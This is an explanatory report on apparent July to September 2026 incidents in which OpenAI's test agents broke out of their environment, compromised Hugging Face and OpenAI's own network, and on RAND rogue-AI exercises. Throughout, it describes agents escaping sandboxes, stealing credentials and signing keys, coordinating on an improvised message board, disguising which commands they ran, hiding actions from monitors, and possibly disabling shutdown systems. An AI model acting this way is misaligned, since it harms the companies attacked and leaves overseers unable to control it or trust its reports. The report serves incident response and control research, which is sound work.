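The worst of the spread took less than three hours. By 19:53 UTC on Saturday the agents had full control of one server, and they built up a set of self-restarting programs across eleven servers. At 21:23 they joined a compromised server to the company's internal VPN. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential that several clusters shared. It gave them administrator rights on those clusters because of an old configuration mistake.

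OpenAI's technical report describes a narrower spread, with administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged foothold in another. It also counts 41 workers on which the agents ran code. Hugging Face describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many agents that ran in separate tests and passed credentials to one another.

The industry's first review was the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). It describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). This conflicts with the daily counts, which peak on the third of five days. The counts are better evidence because they come from the logs.

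The agents took little of what they could reach. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to hold solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Help Net Security reports that they copied three partial datasets, all for CyberGym, which was not the benchmark they were being tested on. They also read an internal database, though network records rule out bulk copying. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories. These belonged to Hugging Face rather than its customers, but an intruder could search them for further flaws.

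### Two days without a firm clock

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and nothing combined them in time. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that correlating signals eventually exposed the compromise.

A large network produces more odd events than people can read, so Hugging Face has a large language model sort them and separate likely problems from daily noise. Sorting events one at a time is not enough, though, if each of them looks harmless. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers. On any given day, 5 percent of them contact an unfamiliar address, 5 percent read a credential they rarely use, and 5 percent log in to a machine that is new to them. That makes 150 alerts a day, nearly all innocent. If the three are independent, the number of servers showing all three on the same day is

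1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.125,

or one server every eight days. Someone can afford to investigate that one at once, even at night.

Real events are less independent than this, because one software update can cause all three on hundreds of servers. An intruder can also spread its steps over several machines so that no single server shows the whole pattern. The agents at Hugging Face worked from short-lived sandboxes and sent instructions through more than a hundred single-use addresses on ordinary public websites, so searching by server or by address would have found only parts of their activity. Tracing a stolen credential works better, because it links the machine it came from to every machine it was used to access.

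According to noze, the last recovered action came after the security team cut network access, so the agents had probably lost their access by 14:14 on Monday, about 42 hours after they took full control of a server. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary of the timeline gives the hour of the first alert or of the first action by a person, so it is unclear from them how much of that time passed before an alert, how much before somebody read it, and how much while staff worked on cutting the access.

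Some outside evidence supports the dates. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents stored tools and stolen files. A threat-monitoring service recorded the agents' uploads from 17:01 UTC on Saturday to 01:38 on Sunday, which matches the period of fastest spread. So traces of the attack were on the company's own public site about 45 hours before the last recorded action.

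After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The wording suggests that weekend alerts used to wait longer, although the company does not say so. If a severe alert had gone out at 19:53 on Saturday, it might have reached a responder in ten minutes. With 45 minutes for approval, as in Booz Allen's simulation, and one minute to cut the access, the agents would have been out by 20:49, before they joined the VPN and nearly two hours before they got administrator rights on the clusters.

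But faster paging would not have helped if the software had still rated the signals as minor. An owner who copies this change should also test the ratings, for example by having staff imitate part of an intrusion on a Saturday and checking whether anyone is paged.

### Removing the agents

Hugging Face lists what it did without giving times, so the list may not be in strict order. It starts with the entry route, which was sensible because the agents sent instructions in as datasets and got some of the results back through Hugging Face's own public interface. Blocking the workers' outside connections would have left that channel open, so staff had to close the flaws in the processing software or stop the service.

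They also removed the agents' programs and rebuilt the compromised servers. This was difficult. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents had scattered harmless code from their test around the network, and it closely resembled rootkits (malware that hides inside an operating system). Where staff could not tell the two apart, they rebuilt the system. In total, they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images (stored copies of software known to be good).

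Rebuilding every machine that might be compromised suits a cloud company, which can start a fresh server in minutes. A water utility that did the same with its controllers would have to run a third of its pumps by hand during the rebuild, so it has more reason to compare each controller's program with a master copy first.

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials that the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution, and had replaced all of them by the time of the Cloud Security Alliance's review. It also tightened its admission controls, the rules that decide which programs a cluster will run. A strict rule can refuse any program that asks for access to the whole server, the access that the agents' program had on Saturday evening. Hall (2026), in *Ordinary Weaknesses, Machine-Speed Consequences*, notes that each cluster now has its own credentials and calls all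 the repairs conventional.

Finally, staff checked the software that Hugging Face publishes, because the agents had obtained write access to the company's source code and a hidden change could have spread the attack to users. They found no unauthorised changes in the code or its build instructions. They also compared the published packages with their expected digests. A digest is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

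Both checks were necessary because the digest will match a malicious package if an intruder changes the source code before the company builds it. The list of expected digests also has to be stored where the intruder could not edit it.

### Credentials, footholds and the wrong order

Suppose 30 compromised servers share one credential, and staff can rebuild three servers an hour. If staff issue a new credential at the start, the agents' programs on the last servers have up to ten hours to read it. If staff leave the old credential valid until they finish, the agents can use it to log in to the rebuilt servers. In either case, staff may have to start the rebuild again.

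The solution is to revoke the old credential and issue the new one in separate steps. Staff isolate the servers and revoke the old credential immediately, then give the new one only to servers they have rebuilt. The service is down between the two steps. With a separate credential for each cluster, staff could bring the clusters back one by one, which is a practical reason for the change Hugging Face made.

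The agents had also stolen a signing key, which a system uses to produce temporary access tokens, so they could make valid tokens of their own. Cancelling every known token would not have kept them out while the servers still trusted that key.

| What staff leave in place | How the agents get back in |
|---|---|
| The flaw in the processing software | They upload another dataset |
| Their programs on a few servers | The programs read the new credentials |
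| Stolen credentials | They log in to rebuilt servers |
| The stolen signing key | They make new tokens |

A company that has been attacked may not know every credential it needs to replace. OpenAI reports that on 20 July, a week after the agents lost their access, it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face may already have replaced some of these. But the agents had also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, and a company that looks only for secrets stolen from its own servers could easily miss those. Hugging Face's advice to all its users to replace their access tokens was therefore useful.

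### Commercial models that refused to help

Before the staff could list the stolen credentials, they had to work out what the agents had done. They had their own platform's logs and, during the response, had retrieved more from an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. There were far too many logs to read by hand.

The staff gave the material to leading commercial AI models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. An investigation involves submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anybody can download and run it.

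GLM-5.2 helped the staff rebuild the timeline and decode data that the agents had scrambled. The decoding mattered to the clean-up because, according to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25 percent of the exposed secrets. If the company had replaced only those, the rest would still have worked. The staff could decode the data because the agents had left their encryption keys behind. If a more careful intruder left no keys, the only safe course would be to replace every credential that a compromised machine could have read.

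Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of an expert panel, reports that it took about a day, compared with three or four in the past. The time saved is approximate because both sources compare the AI analysis with past work, not with a manual analysis of the same logs.

The defenders also concluded from the logs that they were dealing with agents. iTnews lists some of the signs, such as long stretches of incoherent text. The agents also repeated actions that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another. The review warns that later models, or agents directed by an experienced person, may not leave such traces.

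### Whether to keep a model in reserve

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model before an incident and to have it ready on their own infrastructure. An outside provider then cannot block the work, and the stolen credentials in the logs stay inside the company.

Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it gains if others follow its advice. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that owners should test their tools on real malicious material before an attack. Otherwise they may discover the refusals during one, as Hugging Face did.

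A model kept in reserve also carries risks. Forrester, a consultancy, points out that Hugging Face's staff had to make a supply-chain and governance decision during an active incident because they needed a tool that worked. Vetting the model early avoids that rush, but no test can prove that a downloaded model has no hidden behaviour. The owner can limit any damage it could do by running it on an isolated machine, where it can read copies of the logs but cannot reach the network under investigation.

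The analysis may also be wrong. Suppose staff check 300 events that the model labelled harmless and find no mistakes. That sounds reassuring, but if 1 percent of the labels were wrong, a clean sample of this size would still turn up with probability

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

So an error rate of almost 1 percent remains plausible, which would mean up to 176 mistakes in 17,600 events. Most would concern failed commands that hardly matter, but one might concern the theft of an administrator's credential. Responders should therefore replace every credential that a compromised machine could read, and use the model's list only to add to those replacements.

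An intruder could also hide instructions in its commands to make the analyst's model skip certain events, much as the decoy researchers hid messages in their servers. Defenders shouldn't count on the model to detect these instructions. They can have it cite the original log entry for each finding, and also run ordinary searches for logins and new accounts.

Many owners don't have Hugging Face's computers or staff. A contract with a forensics firm that has already tested such a model would make more sense for a small water utility. The utility could instead apply early for approved access to a hosted model. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable cyber models to special programmes. Approval might reduce the refusals, but the utility would still send stolen credentials to another company.

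If every model fails, people can do the analysis by hand. Rob T. Lee of SANS compares this to riding an ordinary bicycle instead of an electric one. Manual analysis is slower, which is another reason to cut access before it is complete.

The incident also entered the policy debate over open models. Help Net Security reports that Nvidia cited it when launching an alliance to promote open models for defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access might in some cases help attackers more than defenders, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the matter. Hugging Face's experience shows that one defender needed an open model, but not how many attackers would benefit from the same release. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

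### How much was new

Joshua Wright, one of the SANS panellists, found no new methods in the attack. The agents escaped a sandbox, stole credentials, raised their privileges and moved between machines, as human intruders have done for decades. He said the outcome was hard to argue with, but rated the agents well below the best human attackers because they mixed clever moves with baffling ones.

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) calls the attack very sophisticated. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which takes considerable skill even though the method is old. But the step that gave them access to several clusters at once needed only a stolen credential with too many rights.

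Persistence changed more than the methods did. A longer extract from the timeline, posted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes how each sandbox started from scratch, and how the agents rebuilt their tools every time and went back to earlier leads. Most of their actions led nowhere. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a way through, and that attempts are independent:

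| | 100 attempts | 17,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Present weaknesses | 2% | 97% |
| After the owner fixes nine in ten | 0.2% | 30% |

These figures are only illustrative, and they would be lower if they accounted for how often the agents repeated themselves. But they show how an attacker with ordinary skills can become dangerous by not stopping. The usual repairs still help a great deal, but they no longer reduce the risk to a level an owner can ignore, because the agents can try whatever weaknesses remain. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

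The number of attempts also helped to hide the attack. The few successful steps were scattered among thousands of failures, and the agents kept trying new routes while staff were still connecting those events. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance told the SANS panel that this swarming was the one really new behaviour. Agents can try everything at the same time, whereas a human team works to a schedule and picks its targets.

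The SANS Internet Storm Center was more sceptical when only the first disclosures were out. It warned that an AI company may benefit from claims that its model is powerful, and advised readers to treat them as marketing until someone corroborated them. Hugging Face's timeline has since provided much of that corroboration for the intrusion itself, because it comes from the victim's own records.

The next attack may be harder to detect than this one, in which the agents were noisy and repetitive because nobody had told them to be stealthy. An agent that took a hundred careful steps over a month would leave an alert-sorting model much less to correlate. Lee recommends that security teams rehearse against a stealthier version of the attack. Wright expects decoys and isolation to hold up better than detectors that look for known patterns, because future models will learn from everything published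 about this attack.

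## OpenAI, July 2026: tracing and stopping its own agents

Hugging Face had cut the agents off by the afternoon of 13 July, but OpenAI was still running the models behind them. Over the next six days, agents took over part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI noticed the takeover on 19 July and linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests the next day. It was still finding copies of the models on 29 July.

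The agents had left their test environment through weaknesses in shared software. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response comes from its technical report of 26 August and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for the investigation.

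OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on a shared server. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Three early warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier, according to OpenAI:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
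|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The team that saw it let the work continue |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, but advised that stopping it was unnecessary |
| 5 July | An intruder with administrator rights on the shared server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it |

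The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and later that day they set up a new message board.

On 5 July, staff closed the hole the intruder had used and removed its accounts. That would have made sense against an outsider, but this intruder was OpenAI's own test, and restarting the test brought it back. The agents also still had the same reason to look for a way out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the July message board were among those 198.

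Rebuilding the server could not change what the models had learned either. While the earlier message board existed, OpenAI had trained the research model that led the intrusion. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools and channels they were not supposed to use.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and admits that some early signals should have led to a faster response. A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that staff saw the board more than once and chose not to stop work or tell their superiors. On 27 June, the responders had identified the message board but still let the test run, which supports at least part of that criticism.

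They may have worried less once they knew the scan came from an authorised test. But knowing who started an AI agent doesn't show that it is still doing what it was asked to do. An owner who traces an alert to its own agent should keep treating the alert as serious until someone has checked the agent's actions against its task.

### The alert on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions. The requests came from accounts that belonged to the shared server. OpenAI gives the times of what followed:

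| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Staff delete the administrator account |

Staff therefore took five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents, and the agents did much of the damage in that time. Pausing the agents within 30 minutes would have stopped them more than two hours before they read the secrets.

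Staff first had to work out that the alert came from ExploitGym. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the server. Like a shared operator login in a plant, a shared credential makes it hard to trace an action to its source. If staff cannot tell which run caused a severe alert, they may have to pause every run that could have caused it.

### How the two companies' evidence fitted together

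When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it described an autonomous agent but said it did not know which model the agent used, according to Scientific American. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff examined files from an account their agents had used on an outside storage service. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. It had also come across the storage account and the name of OpenAI's server.

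| Shared evidence | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | An intruder had taken them | Its agents had stored them |
| Storage account | It appeared in the intrusion | Its agents had used it |
| Server name | It appeared in the intrusion | The server was its own |

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

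Matching credentials alone would not have established that this was a single incident, because two unrelated intruders can steal or find the same credential, but a few independent matches together can establish it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds of a single incident were 1 to 99 before the companies shared their evidence. If matching credentials are 50 times as likely in a single incident as in two separate ones, the odds rise to 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34 percent. If a match on the storage account is 100 times as likely in a single incident, the odds rise further to 5,000 to 99, or about 98 percent. The second match would add less if both clues could have come from the same leaked file.

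The companies could have made this comparison earlier without sharing any secrets. A victim can send AI providers a digest of each stolen credential, and the providers can compare these with digests of the credentials in their agents' files. This is safe for long random tokens but not for ordinary passwords, which someone could guess and check against the digest. OpenAI's agents had posted live Hugging Face credentials on their message board on 11 July. If Hugging Face had sent out digests with its disclosure on 16 July, a search of the board could have produced a match three days before OpenAI's alert.

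### What each step left running

Stopping a model at its source means finding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and everything that runs them. Developers save many versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and can run each one separately. The table lists each step OpenAI reports and what could have continued after it.

| Date | Step | What it stopped | What could continue |
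|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Stopping active ExploitGym runs | The agents in those tests | Programs and accounts they had created, and the same models in other work |
| 20 July | Ending six agent-created workloads | Programs that could run without the agents | Accounts that could start new ones |
| 20 July | Disabling 311 repositories | Messages through those repositories | Each agent's own work, and other channels |
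| 20 July | Removing 22 administrator accounts | Logins through those accounts | Logins with forged credentials |
| 20 July | Blocking ExploitGym and cutting outbound access | New runs of the test, and contact with outside systems | Models inside the network, and files already outside it |
| By 23 July | Shutting down the research model family and locking its weights | Further decisions by the known copies | Copies that staff had missed |
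| 25 July | Halting all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | New versions based on it | Copies that staff had missed |
| 29 July | Shutting down another checkpoint | A copy that had received little traffic | Any copy still missing from the list |

Staff were right to stop the agents first. An active agent can replace a deleted account within seconds, while a program it left behind usually does only what it was coded to do. But staff also had to deal with those programs, because they can keep running after the agents stop. At the hypothetical water plant, the scheduled job kept raising the set point after the provider shut down the model.

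The dates also show how easily a company can announce a shutdown too soon. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day, staff found the other checkpoint from the same family. The statement may have been accurate about the model it described, but a reader could reasonably have concluded that no related model was still running.

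None of these steps would have reached a copy on someone else's computers. OpenAI also did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to customers, which had played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI says the customer version has safeguards that the company had left out of the tests. In the company's own trials, the instructions and software of its commercial chatbot made attacks on infrastructure rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

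Withdrawing a commercial model would also stop its harmless uses. The hypothetical water plant could keep running, because its PLC takes over when the AI's commands stop arriving. At a plant without such a fallback, the pump might stop because of an incident in another country. Providers therefore need to be able to stop a single run, or block a single customer or tool, as well as withdraw the whole model.

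### An inventory of copies and descendants

The checkpoint found on 29 July shows why a developer needs an inventory of its checkpoints before an incident. For each checkpoint, the inventory should record every place where the weights are stored, every program that can run them, and every model derived from them, including later versions of the same model and other models trained on its output.

An inventory can be incomplete, and staff can estimate by how much if they search in two different ways. Suppose a search of the storage systems finds 30 copies, a search of network traffic finds 24, and 20 copies appear in both. The searches have found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 copies in all. The traffic search found 20 of the 30 copies in storage, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all copies, the total is

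24 / (2/3) = 36,

so about two are still missing. This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the searches are independent. A forgotten copy that hardly anyone uses is easy for both to miss, so the true number is probably higher.

Staff can't identify every model they may need to stop by ancestry alone. On 19 July, some of the agents attacking OpenAI ran on a different internal model, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model. This model had found material that earlier agents left behind. The inventory should therefore also list which models can read the same storage.

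### Clearing leftovers without losing evidence

The material included a signing key, which the agents used to make themselves a new administrator credential. Staff had to replace the signing key to keep the agents out, as with the key stolen from Hugging Face.

After stopping the agents, staff therefore have to search shared storage for keys, programs and notes, and replace every key they find. They should copy the material to storage that no AI agent can read before deleting the originals, because investigators may need it. In this case, the files from the storage account connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI preserved the server's storage on 5 July and the outside account's files later that month.

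Investigators also need to check the agents' own records. METR found that agents had tried to hide how they obtained their answers, because they thought the test's scoring program would read their transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had in some places made it look as if it had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scoring programs or monitors used. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. A record of network connections, kept on a machine the agents cannot reach, would help investigators check what an agent did.

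### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, they would have to justify continuing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the run.

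The whole process can take an hour. That would have been fast enough to protect the stored secrets on 19 July, but too slow for an agent like the one in Booz Allen's laboratory, which reached the control zone in 16 minutes.

The new monitors examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this evidence is weakened because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals, which is less of a problem for monitors that also check actions.

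The people who decide whether a run continues also need to be independent of the team that wants its results. OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. A sensible rule would let any responder pause a run but require approval from outside the research team to restart it, much as a plant should make it easier to cut a connection than to restore it.

### The run that did not stop in September

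The new procedures soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. Monitoring raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

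That was five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed. Staff may have been waiting for the automatic shutdown to act, in which case having it slowed their response. An automatic stop should therefore report whether it has succeeded, and staff should stop the run themselves if no confirmation arrives within a minute or two.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did better in a similar case. It was testing an OpenAI model on 28 July when monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

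After the September incident, OpenAI abandoned training of that model. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. An 11-day pause would have started on 20 September, but OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September, so parts of it may have been shorter.

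The escapes show that the pause was useful, because the weaknesses would otherwise have remained when training resumed. They are also a reason to be cautious about the repairs. OpenAI says its testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may exist.

### Shutdown without a human decision

OpenAI wants to go further and have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is already working on a system that ends a test if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company described this work to two members of Congress in a letter. The case for automated shutdown is strong because people took hours to act on a valid alert on both 19 July and 20 September.

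False stops are the obvious cost. Suppose the software wrongly stops a given training run on 1 percent of days. A run that lasts 60 days gets through without a false stop with a probability of only

0.99^60 ≈ 55%.

This is tolerable if a stop only pauses the work. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour loses at most an hour's work, plus the time staff need to investigate and restart it. If every false stop destroyed days of work, researchers would press for a less sensitive monitor. An automatic stop for an AI that runs a pump would also need a fallback like the water plant's PLC.

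An agent may also take over the system meant to stop it. The 956 secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The agents also gained administrator rights over the software that starts and stops programs in part of the research network. An agent with both kinds of access could try to suppress the monitoring tool's alerts and restart any programs the shutdown system had stopped.

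One defence is to give each run a permission that expires, like the AI's authority at the water plant. A separate system could renew the permission every ten minutes as long as the monitors were reporting normally, so silencing the monitors would stop the run. The equipment that enforces the limit, such as a switch that cuts the servers' network connection, must be outside the network administrators' control. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights could remove the limit. A fault in the renewal system would stop every run at once, so this design suits research better than a service that hospitals or power plants depend on.

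### How much outsiders have checked

The account of the shutdown comes from OpenAI, which had to carry it out. Hugging Face's records independently support the link between the two incidents, and CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI, checked some of the main findings. But the figures of six workloads, 311 repositories and 22 accounts are OpenAI's own, as are the dates it stopped its models.

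METR did not examine the shutdown because OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the alert and the response. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges considering whether a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

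OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR concludes instead that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. In its August post, OpenAI partly agrees, saying that most of the agents already had the answer but believed the program would also check how they had obtained it. Staff therefore could not have relied on the agents stopping once they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained.

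In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

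The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review such investigations, with access to the training data and permission to run the models. Outside researchers could also test shutdown by choosing a harmless model without warning, asking the company to stop every copy, and then searching for any still running.

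## RAND's rogue-AI exercises: when no single operator can stop the system

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its agents because the models behind them ran on its own computers. Suppose instead that copies of a capable AI are running on thousands of computers in many countries, some in rented data centres and some in offices whose owners haven't noticed. The copies are attacking water and power systems, and either nobody knows who started them or the company that did can no longer stop them.

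This scenario is hypothetical. Much of the work on how governments might respond to it comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation.

### A crisis in two turns

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the senior officials on the US National Security Council who advise the president in a crisis.

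In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants must recommend a response without knowing who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computers worldwide and have started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

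Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, seven of whom had held senior decision-making posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run had only officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

### Responses that exclude one another

The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. The last column of the table is an inference from the other two.

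| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Danger if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | A war with a country whose help the US needs |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China | Time lost while an AI spreads |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks | Trusting the attacker, if it was China |

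Participants in every run wanted the government to invest in faster attribution because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

Investigators in the scenario needed a week, about as long as OpenAI and Hugging Face needed in July 2026. That case was fairly easy because the two companies could compare records. A month after the attacks on American water utilities that summer, CISA still had not named a culprit. A government should expect to make its first decisions without knowing who is behind an attack.

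Tracing the computers that sent the commands would not show whether anyone had ordered the attack either. If agents like OpenAI's had escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would have traced the commands to American computers, even though no one had ordered the attack.

The participants also looked for "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever is responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre by mistake could still do harm, for example by cutting a hospital off from its records, but it is much easier to reverse than a military mobilisation.

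### What the participants lacked

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the machines most at risk and leave the rest running, but they doubted the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies, some abroad, that make and run them. Participants also had no list of infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the government's general list of critical sectors.

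Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because an agent that controls a machine's software may be able to block a remote shutdown command. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

They also wanted a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, though most people with those skills work for AI companies. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a way to counterattack. One group pointed out that the agents might already have compromised the telephone networks, which would make it hard to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

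An exercise can reveal gaps like these with little effort. If experienced officials cannot say what to unplug first, they would probably struggle in a real crisis too. But this exercise doesn't show how likely the scenario is, because RAND wrote it, or whether any response would work, because nobody had to carry one out. The design also encouraged the interest in attribution by withholding the culprit in the first turn and revealing it with certainty in the second. Real investigators would probably have offered competing theories. RAND plans further runs in which participants may be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would test whether quick attribution helps as much as participants expected.

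Other exercises revealed some of the same problems. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, also published by RAND, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report that governments depended on what the AI developer chose to share and that international negotiations were too slow. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) say two exercises at their institute exposed a gap in understanding of what losing control of an AI would involve.

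### An electromagnetic pulse

Some participants had suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons as a counterattack. Vermeer (2025), who also worked on the exercise, examined this idea and two others in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND publication PE-A4361-1). He chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened the survival of the government or of people on a large scale. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his conclusions do not cover them.

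A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces voltages in wires on the ground. At the pulse's maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long picks up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which leaves 50 volts, and large data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

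Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 weapons. They could not all explode at once, because the atmosphere has to recover between pulses.

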